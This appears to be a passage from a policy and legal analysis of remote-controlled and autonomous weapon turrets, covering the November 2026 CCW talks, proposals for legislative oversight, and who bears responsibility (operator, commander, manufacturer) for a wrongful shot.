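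American evidence supports the concern about speed, though none of it comes from a checkpoint. In October 2026 GAO, the congressional watchdog, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), six officials had identified risks in using their systems in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not match the department's responsible-AI guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. The department has more than 300 projects, so these ten are too few to estimate a department-wide rate, and some were at an early stage. The office that teaches the guidelines had filled only three of its ten posts by February. According to the Arms Control Association, the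 Pentagon's budget request would also cut funding for its operational test office by two-thirds. The Senate draft would have that office check autonomous weapons.

The Pentagon is making combat performance part of how it selects autonomous systems. In an October letter quoted in MeriTalk's *Pentagon Details New Acquisition Model for Autonomous Warfare*, two officials wrote that "competitions, exercises and combat performance" would determine which systems it expands and which it cuts. Combat can show that a weapon hits enemy vehicles, but it is a poor guide to wrongful shots at a checkpoint, where a hit on the wrong person may look like a success unless someone investigates.

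Fast approval of counter-drone weapons could affect people on the ground. In a memo signed on 28 September, Hegseth asks lawyers to finish reviews of these weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, and allows interim approvals when tests indicate a low or manageable risk. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that the services may not repeat a safety review for the same system and use unless a material change creates new risk. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that the department issued a corrected copy in November.

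There is a good case for approving counter-drone weapons quickly, because drones can kill soldiers while a legal review is under way, and the memo does not alter the rules on using the weapons. But some stations, such as the Hopper, can aim at people as well as drones. An army that approved such a station quickly for air defence would need to treat moving it to a checkpoint as a new use, with new tests and a new legal review, so that the urgency of the drone threat did not excuse weak checks there.

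### Firing rules, training and permission for a trial

Even when a turret has passed every test, its operators need rules for opening fire that are suited to remote use. Rules written for a soldier in the street depend on the soldier being able to shout, hear an answer and walk closer. An operator's rules have to specify how to warn someone through a loudspeaker, how long to wait, what to do if the picture freezes, and who else must agree before the operator fires. It is unclear whether the Israeli army adapted its rules in this way for its turrets.

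Training has to cover the same points. Under the American directive, the military must certify that operators can exercise appropriate judgement and follow the law of war and the applicable firing rules. The controls must clearly show which actions the operator performs and which the software performs. Operators of a turret that times its own shot would need to practise cancelling the shot after pulling the trigger, ideally with actors who drop a stone or raise their hands at the last moment.

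Whoever authorises a trial should put its limits in writing, such as the permitted munitions, the hours of use, the number of rounds, an end date and the injuries that would stop it. In Hebron, the army restricted the trial to sponge-tipped bullets, but no public record shows which officer authorised it or what result would have counted as failure.

### Notifying a legislature

Lawmakers could ask for these documents if they knew that a trial existed. In October 2026 Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, proposed a duty to tell them. A government would have to notify a designated oversight committee, one with legal access to secret material, within 72 hours of authorising certain autonomous weapons. The notice would contain three things:

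- confirmation that the government had internally established who deployed the system and who commanded the deployment;
- confirmation that someone had assessed proportionality;
- the scope of the targets and the foreseeable harm to others.

The committee could privately question the technical staff behind the internal review, and would publish a summary without the secret parts. Malik and colleagues expect staff would find it harder to keep up a false account under questioning than to write a false report, but say they know of no direct test of this.

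They also compared oversight bodies in six countries and found that at most one could lawfully receive such a notice now. Britain's committee can examine a particular operation only if the committee and the prime minister agree that it is not part of one still under way. Australian law bars its committee from reviewing particular operations, and French law withholds information about current operations and the orders behind them. Germany's committee oversees the intelligence services, not the army's cyber forces, and India's has no legal right to secret briefings. Only the American intelligence committees qualify, and only for operations conducted under intelligence law rather than military command.

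Malik and colleagues scored the bodies themselves and checked their scores with three runs of a language model, a weaker check than a second expert reading. They suggest a fix modelled on Canada, where a minister can block a review of current activity but must give reasons and lift the block when the activity ends. Prompt notice is realistic, since American law already requires it within 48 hours for certain military operations to kill or capture particular people.

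As written, the proposal would not have produced a notice about the Hebron pilot. It covers only offensive cyber weapons that act without a person approving each attack, and a turret with an operator is neither a cyber weapon nor autonomous. It also exempts purely defensive tools, a label an army could easily apply to a checkpoint turret.

If Israel had widened the duty to cover any remote-controlled weapon station that fires at people, the army would have had to tell a committee of the Knesset, Israel's parliament, who had ordered the pilot and what injuries it expected. That would have created a dated record and given members someone to question. But a notice 72 hours after authorisation might arrive after the first shot. The deadline makes sense for a sudden cyber operation, while an army that takes days or weeks to install a turret could easily notify lawmakers before using it.

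A harder problem is that Hebron's Palestinians cannot vote for the Knesset. A member who questioned the pilot would gain no votes from them and might lose the votes of settlers the turret was supposed to protect. Malik and colleagues start from the idea that a legislature restrains force used on behalf of its own citizens, but in Hebron the army uses that force against people who cannot vote for the legislature.

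In an occupied territory, a better notice would therefore also reach people outside the Knesset. The army could publish the summary in Arabic before the first use, let residents submit evidence to the committee, and send the full notice to an outside body with staff in the territory, such as the ICRC. Residents would still have no vote. The army might object that an outside body could leak its methods, but South Korea's army accepts a comparable check by the United Nations Command.

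## International talks on autonomous weapons and what they leave out

National checks bind only the state that adopts them. The main talks on common rules take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In 2023 they asked their Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) to draft "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group met for 30 days over three years and adopted its final report in early September 2026.

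### What the November 2026 conference decided

The CCW's Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. Member states agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to WAMC's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). The Turkish news outlet Anews reported that the expert group will draft the text and recommend its legal force, including whether it should become a binding protocol.

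Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided over the talks, said some delegations objected to the word "negotiate", and states agreed on "develop" instead, according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. With either word, states could spend two years on a text that is not binding. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, but she acknowledged that Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted one by the end of 2026.

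### Who wanted a treaty, and why others resisted

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the conference open treaty negotiations. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026), 76 states supported negotiations by September, including 70 CCW members, a majority. A Swissinfo report excerpted in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) put the number at nearly 100 by the conference. Austria had argued at a preparatory meeting that another round of discussion would not settle the remaining disputes and that, without common rules, each country would interpret the law in its own way.

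Russia led the opposition. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, describes Russia stalling from the first day while American delegates looked for wording that everyone could accept. At the preparatory meeting, recorded in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Russia argued that existing law already applies fully to these weapons, that the weapons can reduce the harm done in war, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control.

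The United States also resisted a binding treaty. According to WAMC, it wanted more freedom to develop the weapons, as did Russia. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that opposition from three arms producers, the United States, Russia and Israel, weakened the agreement. Israel's broader reasons are unclear, although it has insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the definition.

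Turkey, where newspapers have described automatic guns on the Syrian border, told the expert group that its work should not become the basis for a binding treaty. According to a United Nations transcript, Turkey also said that references to human control should not require constant direct control in every phase of a weapon's use. The position of Britain, France and Germany is less clear. Antena 3 lists them among the states that preferred a non-binding agreement, but also reports that European states were willing to consider a new protocol.

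Treaty supporters have far more votes in the UN General Assembly, where no single state has a veto. In December 2025 the full Assembly voted 164 to 6, with 7 abstentions, to ask CCW members to finish the draft elements "with a view to future negotiations", as the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025) records. In October 2026 its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5 for a stronger resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges 'action' to rein in 'merciless' autonomous weapons* (2026). Support stayed about the same for the stronger request, but neither resolution obliges a state to negotiate.

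### A ban on weapons that target people

The ICRC wants a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed prohibiting any such weapon "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The ICRC finds it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which these weapons would not create a serious risk of unlawful attacks on civilians or on wounded or surrendering soldiers. It also warned that weapons built for war could end up in law enforcement, where human rights law allows force only as a last resort.

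The ICRC's wording would prohibit an autonomous gun that fired at anyone who crossed a line. It would limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks and radars. A bus would not qualify, because one that carried soldiers in the morning may be back in civilian use when the weapon strikes.

Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition, wants a similar ban. The coalition also wants to prohibit weapons that people cannot meaningfully control and regulate the rest, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). The coalition's director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that delaying a binding treaty puts civilians at risk.

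The draft the expert group considered in its last session contained no ban on targeting people. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch still urged states to adopt the draft, saying in the organization's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2026) that this ban and references to human rights law could wait for treaty negotiations. That was a reasonable compromise if negotiations were about to begin, but the November conference did not agree to start them.

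### Armed conflict and policing

An instrument limited to international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, would leave out most of what soldiers and police do at a checkpoint. The *Rolling text* (2025), a December draft from the GGE on LAWS, required human judgement and control to ensure compliance with "international law, in particular IHL". On 1 September 2026 Docherty welcomed similar wording because it left room for human rights law.

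Four days later, little of that room remained. According to Human Rights Watch, states including Russia and the United States had insisted on changes, and the adopted report referred only to the law of armed conflict. It also dropped references to ethics, to the design and development of weapons, and to whether a weapon is predictable and explainable. The last two omissions matter for accountability because a wrongful shot could result from an engineer's choices or from an unexplained software fault.

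At the preparatory meeting, Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, described the final requirement a little differently, as compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". This wording could help people in occupied territory. The UN Human Rights Committee holds that the right to life still applies during a conflict, so a lawyer could argue that the phrase includes human rights law. The argument would not work on the Evros or the US–Mexico border, where no armed conflict exists.

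Another obstacle is that the convention does not cover riots and isolated violence short of armed conflict, under an amendment its members agreed in 2001. Thöni also described the next two years' work in terms of what humanitarian law prohibits and what states can regulate.

This limit could let an army choose the more convenient label for each weapon. It could avoid the stricter law-enforcement rules by describing a machine gun at a fence as part of a war, and avoid the new instrument by describing an autonomous tear-gas turret as a policing tool. A court might reject either label, but only after someone had been hurt and had found a court willing to hear the case.

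The December draft requires states to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating incidents that may violate the law of armed conflict. A shot that broke only human rights law would not trigger this duty, and the draft does not require anyone outside the force to investigate.

### Weapons with an operator

The chair's June 2026 draft definition covered systems that "can identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention by a human operator, according to the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026). A weapon falls outside this definition if a soldier chooses each person it fires at. On the available evidence, the turrets in Hebron and al-Aroub, the Roeh-Yoreh towers in Gaza and South Korea's K-6 machine gun would not qualify.

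States argued more about weapons that attack some time after a person has chosen the target. Part of the definition excludes a system when people have already determined a "specific group of targets". In den Bosch recorded on 4 September that this means a group that people themselves have identified, such as a particular formation. A category within which the software picks its own targets does not count, so a system that works this way is still covered.

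This distinction between a specific group and a category could produce an odd result at a checkpoint. If an operator marked thirty people pushing at a gate and the gun then shot them one by one without further commands, its owner could argue that the operator had chosen a specific group, so the gun was not an autonomous weapon. But a gun that by itself carried out an order to shoot "anyone who crosses the line" would be covered, because that order describes a category.

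Ireland considered the exclusion a loophole. It told the expert group that an operator's assessment becomes less reliable the longer a system runs and the farther it travels, according to the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Brazil proposed considering the time and circumstances of the attack. Bangladesh preferred "a group of specific targets", so that a person would have to choose each target individually. Bangladesh's wording would be safer at the gate, where some of the thirty people may be trying to leave.

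A delegation quoted in another United Nations transcript replied that the essential question is who chooses the target, and that the exact moment of the attack matters less. This argument is good when a missile is fired at a particular tank, because the tank remains a military target. It is weaker when an operator has selected a person for throwing a stone and that person has since put up his hands.

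A turret with an operator could still fall within the definition, which depends on what a system can do. If the "automatic" mode in Smart Shooter's brochures lets the SMASH Hopper choose targets, the Hopper would meet the definition even if soldiers never used that mode. Meeting the definition would not make it illegal. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4* reports that several delegations stressed that the definition only determines which weapons the rules cover, and that the prohibitions come separately.

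### The word "lethal"

Under the December draft, a weapon can count as a lethal autonomous weapon even if its user employs it only to injure people or damage objects. A turret that chose its own targets would therefore not be excluded just because its sponge-tipped bullets usually wound people rather than kill them.

Several states have still wanted the word "lethal" to have a larger role in the definition. Reaching Critical Will, which monitors the talks, lists China, India, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Russia, Ukraine and the United States among those that insisted on keeping the word because it is in the group's mandate. In September South Korea, which plans to install more remote-fired weapons on its own border, proposed adding "lethal force" to the main sentence of the definition. It argued that this would respect the plain meaning of the mandate without changing the clause on injuries.

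Panama objected that "lethal" has no basis in humanitarian law, which protects civilians from injury as well as death. Ireland said South Korea's addition would upset a careful compromise. New Zealand warned that if the words went in, the text would also have to explain that they describe what the weapon can do, not the result of each use.

New Zealand's reading of the definition would probably still cover a turret that fires sponge-tipped bullets, but it might not cover one built to fire only tear gas. But removing "lethal" would do little for people exposed to tear gas, because states are allowed to use it on people only in law enforcement, and an instrument based on the law of armed conflict would barely cover law enforcement.

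The table applies all three limits to weapons from the earlier sections and to two hypothetical ones.

| Weapon | Does software choose the target? | Would the law of armed conflict govern the shot? | Could "lethal" exclude it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turrets in Hebron and al-Aroub, as their maker describes them | No | Not when soldiers are policing | Unlikely for sponge-tipped bullets; possibly for tear gas |
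| Roeh-Yoreh towers in Gaza | No | Yes in fighting; disputed at protests | No |
| Turkey's towers, as newspapers described the 2016 plan | Yes | Not in ordinary border control | No |
| Hypothetical gun that fires by itself at anyone crossing the Yellow Line | Yes | Probably | No |
| Hypothetical turret that chooses protesters and fires tear gas at them | Yes | No, if the protest is separate from any fighting | Possibly |

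Only the hypothetical gun at the Yellow Line would clearly fall under the draft. The December text would restrict how an army used that gun, for example by forbidding attacks on civilians, but unlike the ICRC's proposal, it would not ban guns designed to fire at people.

### What the General Assembly or a separate treaty could change

The General Assembly could start negotiations on a treaty that also covers police and border forces and leaves out the word "lethal". No single state could block the decision, and states that have not joined the CCW could take part. Antena 3 reported that their exclusion from the Geneva talks led to a protest on the last day, when Egypt's delegation shouted at the conference president. The Assembly has already discussed the subject more broadly, in May 2025 consultations that included sessions on humanitarian, security and ethical questions, according to Reaching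 Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025).

Willing states could also write their own treaty, as they did to ban cluster munitions in 2008. It could have the same wide scope but would bind only the states that joined. The United States, Russia and Israel have not joined the cluster munitions treaty, and all three voted against the Assembly's resolution in October. A treaty that Israel did not join would give people in Hebron little direct protection, although it could restrict what other countries' armies buy and use.

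Neither route would automatically cover remote-controlled weapon stations. Even the treaty campaigners want concerns weapons that select and attack targets based on sensor data, as Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) defines them, so it would exclude a turret whose operator chooses each target. If the definition were widened to include every weapon with tracking software, it would also cover many tanks and ships, and the treaty would probably lose much of its support.

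Separate rules for remote force in policing would be more practical. Without waiting for the Geneva talks, governments could build on the UN Human Rights Committee's comment on assemblies and add several measures from the December draft, including controls that operators can understand, training on the software's limits, steps against automation bias and a new review after major changes. All of these would be useful for a turret with an operator.

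Some states prefer to keep the talks within the CCW rather than join a wider process. Russia considers discussions elsewhere counterproductive. Britain told the preparatory meeting that the convention is uniquely suited to the work because it brings together legal, military and technical expertise and is based on humanitarian law. Turkey wants any text to reflect consensus and not interfere with legitimate research and industry.

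The best argument for the CCW is that the main military powers take part in it, and rules they accept would probably affect more weapons than rules they ignore. This argument is much weaker for policing, because even a protocol that every member accepted would not bind a border guard who fired an autonomous weapon outside an armed conflict.

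## Who is responsible: operator, commander, manufacturer or state

None of the texts discussed in Geneva would settle who is responsible for a wrongful shot from a turret with an operator. In a hypothetical case, a turret with live ammunition stands over a checkpoint, and a man lights a firebomb and runs at a soldier. The law-enforcement rules would then allow the operator to shoot him if nothing less would stop him.

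1. At 0 seconds, the operator selects the man on the screen, and the software locks on to him.
2. At 2 seconds, he runs behind a passer-by who is carrying shopping, and the lock jumps to the passer-by.
3. At 3 seconds, the operator pulls the trigger without noticing the jump.
4. At 3.5 seconds, the software lines up the gun and fires. The passer-by dies.

In a hypothetical shooting of a passer-by with a remote-controlled gun, the operator meant to shoot someone else, the commander never ordered anyone to shoot passers-by, and the manufacturer sold a gun that fires only after a soldier pulls the trigger. Everyone involved has an excuse, but no report describes a real shooting like this.

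### The responsibility-gap argument

In 2004 Matthias, in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn can cause harm for which nobody is to blame. The argument has five premises:

1. People are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it, which means that they knew the relevant facts and could choose to act differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, the operator has control as long as it works as the manual describes. If it does something else, the manufacturer is responsible.
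3. A machine that keeps learning while in use will do things that neither of them can predict, and it has to make mistakes in order to learn.
4. People often cannot supervise such a machine, because it works too fast or has more information than they do.
5. Society cannot do without these machines.

Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to hold anyone responsible for some of the harm caused by machines that adapt their own behaviour. One example is a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building and one day strands an executive for half an hour.

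The first two premises apply to a turret, but the others mostly do not. No published description of Smart Shooter's stations mentions learning after delivery, so the maker and the army can test the version that soldiers will use. The operator supervises the gun, although for only one second after the lock jumps. Armies can also do without turrets at checkpoints, since soldiers guarded checkpoints before turrets existed.

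Matthias also gives an example of remote control, in which a technician on Earth is driving a vehicle on Mars in a sandstorm. Signals take 20 minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks nobody is responsible for the loss. A turret's operator may also have a poor picture, but the delay is far shorter, and an operator who cannot see properly can hold fire.

Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, used the responsibility gap to argue against autonomous weapons. He imagines an aircraft run by artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms. A war can be fought justly, he argues, only if someone can be held responsible for the deaths in it, because enemies and their families are owed at least that much respect. He rules out the programmers, unless they were negligent, because an autonomous machine can make choices they did not plan.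 He also rules out the commander, who did not control those choices, and the machine, which cannot be punished because it cannot suffer. Sparrow compares such weapons to child soldiers, who can decide to kill but cannot bear full blame for it.

Sparrow accepts that requiring a person to approve every use of lethal force would avoid the problem in the short to medium term. But he thinks a version of it returns when that person depends on a computer's judgement, like a fighter pilot whose display labels other aircraft as friend or foe. The turret's operator is in a similar position, because the operator chose the right man and the software then applied that choice to somebody else.

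Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015) makes the legal version of the argument. It argues that a machine cannot form criminal intent, that the people around it usually lack the intent or knowledge that criminal law requires, and that immunity and problems of proof block most civil claims. It excludes weapons whose operators have oversight, effective review and a veto over specific targets. The turret's operator has a veto, but one second is hardly enough for an effective review, so part of the argument may still apply.

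### Replies to the argument

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, an article in the same journal as Sparrow's, rejects the argument and contends that autonomous weapons are not morally wrong in principle. One way to support that view is to ask whether the machine really makes decisions. A machine that does may be able to bear blame, but if it only carries out what people designed and ordered, those people are still responsible. A turret is clearly the second kind of machine, since its software has no reasons for switching from one man to another.

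Sparrow's claim about punishment has also been challenged, including in *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots*, an essay in The Gradient. That debate matters little for a turret, because switching it off after a fatal error would be maintenance, and the victim's family would be unlikely to see it as justice.

The claim that commanders cannot be responsible is easier to challenge. An officer who orders artillery fire knows that some shells may land off target and, as Sparrow accepts, remains responsible when they do. Sparrow thinks this reasoning no longer applies once a weapon chooses its own targets. A turret that loses track of a target its operator chose is much more like artillery, so his argument does not excuse the officer who deployed it.

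Champagne and Tonkens, in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must be responsible for everything done in a war. They propose "blank check" responsibility, in which a person of sufficiently high standing accepts responsibility for the machines in advance. The officer's consent would answer Sparrow's worry about unfairness. But a criminal court could not convict a general merely for having volunteered, and a victim's family might find it hollow to see someone punished who had done nothing wrong. The idea would work better for explanations than for punishment, because if a named general had signed for each turret, residents would at least know who had to explain a death.

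One can also question whether someone must be to blame for every death. Sparrow accepts that accidents happen in war and objects only to weapons for which it is typically impossible to hold anyone responsible. Turrets probably do not fit that description. The more common problem will be that several people contributed to a death but none did enough wrong to be guilty of a crime.

### What a prosecutor must prove against the operator

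The operator helped to cause the death by pulling the trigger. But as Justice in Conflict's *Algorithms, Automation and Accountability* (2025) explains, causation is a matter of fact, while criminal responsibility also requires intent, knowledge or recklessness. The operator's guilt therefore depends on what they knew and did in the second between the jump and the trigger pull.

| What the operator did | State of mind | Possible consequence |
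|---|---|---|
| Saw that the lock was on the passer-by and chose to kill him | Intent | War crime or murder |
| Knew that the lock often jumped when people crossed, and fired without checking | Recklessness | Possibly a war crime; probably a crime under national law |
| Did not check again, although a careful operator would have | Negligence | Not a war crime; possibly a lesser crime or a disciplinary offence |
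| Checked, but could not have seen the jump in time | No fault | No personal guilt |

The line between the second and third rows comes from the rule that a war crime must be "wilful". *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) explains that this usually means intentional or reckless. War-crimes law applies only to acts connected with an armed conflict, which includes an occupation. At a peacetime border, a prosecutor would have to rely on national laws on killing.

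In the hypothetical case, the operator had good reason to hurry because the soldier was about to be burned. Hurrying would be much harder to excuse if the man had been throwing stones from 40 metres away.

The lack of time also affects moral blame. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, argues that people can be blamed only if they are able to make the decision, know enough, are free of coercion and can foresee the consequences. Devitt also argues that training can speed up instinctive reactions but not careful reasoning. If so, an army that expects operators to fire within three seconds cannot also expect them to deliberate about each shot, and the officers who set that pace share the blame for predictable mistakes.

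### Measuring the operator's share

Two engineers at Tel Aviv University have tried to measure how much of a decision belongs to the human. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, define the human share as the part of the uncertainty about the final action that the machine's output does not explain:

Resp(Z) = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

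Here Z is the final action and Y is the machine's output. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit, and a certain outcome has 0. H(Z) is the uncertainty about whether the gun will fire. H(Z|Y) is the uncertainty that remains after seeing the machine's output.

In a hypothetical case, a turret displays "fire" half the time and "hold" the other half. The operator follows each signal 95% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. No published account describes such a signal on the West Bank turrets.

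- The gun fires half the time, so H(Z) = 1 bit.
- H(Z|Y) = −0.95 × log₂(0.95) − 0.05 × log₂(0.05) = 0.070 + 0.216 = 0.286 bits.
- Resp(Z) = 0.286 ÷ 1, or about 0.29.

If the operator follows the signal only 70% of the time, the remaining uncertainty is 0.360 + 0.521 = 0.881 bits, and the human share is about 0.88. The share would be 0 for an operator who always obeyed the signal and 1 for an operator whose decisions were unrelated to it.

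Douer and Meyer applied the measure to a simulated weapon that classified objects as targets or non-targets, and assumed a perfectly rational operator who always had the final word. The human share fell below 20% when the machine was more than twice as good as the operator at telling targets from non-targets, and was close to zero when it was more than three times as good. Their main objection to rules that merely require a human "in the loop" is that an operator can have full authority to stop a shot and still have almost no influence on which shots the weapon fires.

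The human share rose when the operator and the designers disagreed about how serious mistakes were. In one set of simulations, a large disagreement raised it from under 10% to between 40% and 50%. An operator who cared much more than the designers about sparing civilians would therefore rely less on the machine, even if the machine was better at detection.

### What the number leaves out

The measure describes the operator's influence but does not establish blame. An operator who follows 95% of signals scores 0.29, whether the operator has learned that the signals are excellent or has stopped paying attention. An operator who does the opposite of what the signal indicates 95% of the time also scores 0.29. Nor does a high score prove that the operator took care. An operator who follows 40% of signals and tosses a coin for the rest will agree with the machine 70% of the time and score 0.88.

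The score also depends on how often the machine signals "fire", even if the operator's habits stay the same. If it does so for only one person in ten and the operator still follows 95% of signals, the gun fires 14% of the time, H(Z) falls to 0.584 bits, and the human share rises to 0.49.

The calculation has a more serious problem in the invented case, because it covers whether the gun fires but not whom it hits. The turret displayed no recommendation and the operator alone decided to fire, so the human share would be close to 1, even though the fatal error was in the tracking. An investigator would have to redefine the action as "shoot this particular person" for the score to be meaningful.

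The simulation also assumed that the human and the machine observed different, unrelated properties of the target, such as its appearance and its radio signals. This assumption fails when an operator and tracking software share one camera, because dust or darkness can mislead both. Real operators are also not perfectly rational. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, asked whether their model could also predict how people behave, and automation bias is one reason to doubt that it could.

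Finally, the score is an average over many decisions, so nobody can calculate it for a single shot. In *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, Douer and Meyer (2023) proposed two other measures for single decisions. The first compares what a rational operator would have believed given all the information with what they would have believed given only the machine's information, and given only their own. It ranges from 0, if the operator's own information added nothing, to 1, if the machine's added nothing.

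The second measure scores how reasonable the action was. Suppose the picture left a 20% chance that the lock was on the wrong man, and an analyst values hitting the attacker at +1, hitting a bystander at −10 and holding fire at 0. Firing is then worth 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 10 = −1.2 on average. It therefore scores e^−1.2, or about 0.30, compared with 1 for holding fire. Doubling all three values would keep their order and proportions the same but lower the score for firing to 0.09. Setting the values also requires someone to decide how many attackers stopped are worth one dead bystander. These measures could help an expert witness explain a shot, but a court should not treat them as a percentage of guilt.

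### How the operator can take the blame for others

Douer and Meyer warn that operators can become "moral crumple zones". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the passengers. Similarly, the human operator of an automated system may absorb the moral and legal blame when the system fails, even if the operator had little control. Besides unjust punishment, they mention the psychological burden on people who blame themselves for something they barely influenced.

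After a shot from a turret, there is a high risk that the operator will be blamed for other people's decisions, because the evidence against the operator is the easiest to find. The log records which soldier pulled the trigger and when. It is less likely to show that an engineer decided two years earlier not to make the software drop its lock on a target when two people crossed paths, or that an officer cancelled the training exercise on crowds. When an army assures the public that a soldier makes every decision, it also implies, perhaps unintentionally, that the soldier is to blame if a shooting is wrongful.

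Operators can shift blame too. A soldier who fired carelessly may blame a software error, and outsiders without access to the recording cannot check the claim. To test whether the operator was at fault, investigators could show the video, up to the trigger pull, to 20 other trained operators who do not know how it ended. If 18 of them also fired, the design or the orders are probably at fault. If 18 noticed the error and held fire, the operator's excuse is weak.

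Devitt proposes settling some questions of responsibility before a weapon is fired. A commander would sign an "advance control directive" for an autonomous weapon after working with it in simulations, exercises and trials, much as patients can write an advance care directive that says how doctors should treat them if they become unable to decide. Armies could adapt the idea to turrets. The directive might, for example, forbid tracking when people are less than two metres apart and require a new lock whenever people cross paths. An operator who broke the limits would answer for that, and the commander would have to explain any death that occurred within them. The danger is that commanders would sign a standard form without doing the tests. Devitt leaves the specific legal requirements to others.

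### Command responsibility and what the commander knew

A commander can be directly guilty of a crime by ordering or planning it. For example, a prosecutor with proof of intent or recklessness could charge an officer who knew that the weapon's target lock often jumped in crowds and ordered operators to fire without checking.

The other way is command responsibility, which punishes a superior for failing to act. Human Rights Watch lists what a prosecutor must prove:

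- a subordinate committed a crime;
- the superior knew, or had reason to know, about it;
- the superior failed to take necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish it;
- the superior had effective control over the subordinate.

A commander is liable under the doctrine of command responsibility only if a subordinate committed a crime. With an autonomous weapon, this requirement cannot be met, because a machine cannot commit a crime. With a remote-controlled turret, it depends on whether the operator committed one. If the operator was merely negligent, no war crime took place, so the commander had none to prevent or punish. The commander is then not liable under this doctrine, even if the commander was more negligent than the operator.

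If the operator was reckless, the case depends on what the commander knew. Malik and colleagues compare two tests that international courts have used. In the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general, appeal judges at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia rejected a negligence standard. They required that the superior actually had information available that gave notice of offences, and held that it was not enough to know of just any risk, however low. Under the broader test in the Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, a military commander can be liable if, in the circumstances, they "should have known" of the offences.

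Suppose the lock on this turret had jumped eleven times in a month.

| What reached the commander | "Had reason to know" (*Blaškić*) | "Should have known" (Rome Statute) |
|---|---|---|
| Reports that operators were firing without checking the lock | Probably met | Probably met |
| Only technicians' reports that the lock jumped | Doubtful, since they describe a fault and not a crime | Arguable |
| Nothing, because nobody collected reports | Not met | Arguable, if a competent commander would have asked for them |

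The last row shows a weakness in the narrower test, which leaves a commander who never asks for fault reports safer from prosecution than one who does. A rule that automatically sent every report to the commander would remove that advantage. It would be easy to follow with turrets because the video and the log already exist. The commander's control is also easier to prove than with an autonomous weapon, since the commander can order an operator to stop, discipline them or shut the turret down.

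### The manufacturer and the defect

A simple starting point is Matthias's second premise, that the user is responsible if the turret worked as the manual described and the maker is responsible if it did not. If the sales contract repeated the claim by Smart Shooter's chief executive that no bystander can be hit, the passer-by's death would be strong evidence that the turret had not worked as described. If the manual instead warned that the lock may jump when people cross, then by Sparrow's reasoning, responsibility would shift to the army that used the turret anyway.

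Human Rights Watch analysed product liability claims under American law because it considers the United States relatively friendly to people who sue. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its own specifications. As of 2015, Human Rights Watch found that American courts did not appear to have applied this category to software. A product has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable danger. Human Rights Watch expected design-defect claims to be difficult also, because a new kind of weapon has few similar products to compare it with.

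Both claims would be easier to make against a turret than against an autonomous weapon. When an autonomous weapon kills a civilian, it may be impossible to tell whether it malfunctioned or made a permitted attack that caused incidental harm. With the turret, the recording would show that the operator selected one man and the gun shot another. A lawyer could also propose a specific alternative design, such as software that cancels the shot if the lock moves to another person. The maker might reply that this would leave the soldier undefended at the worst moment, and a court would have to weigh that risk against the risk of shooting the wrong person.

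Immunity may end a lawsuit against a manufacturer early. American courts protect a military contractor if the government approved precise specifications, the weapon met them, and the contractor did not hide dangers it knew about. They also block claims that arise from combat. The first protection is weaker when an army buys an off-the-shelf product, such as a turret from a catalogue. But Human Rights Watch expects judges to see the army as the proper defendant, because it is an expert buyer that chose the weapon and how to use it. Courts in other countries might decide differently.

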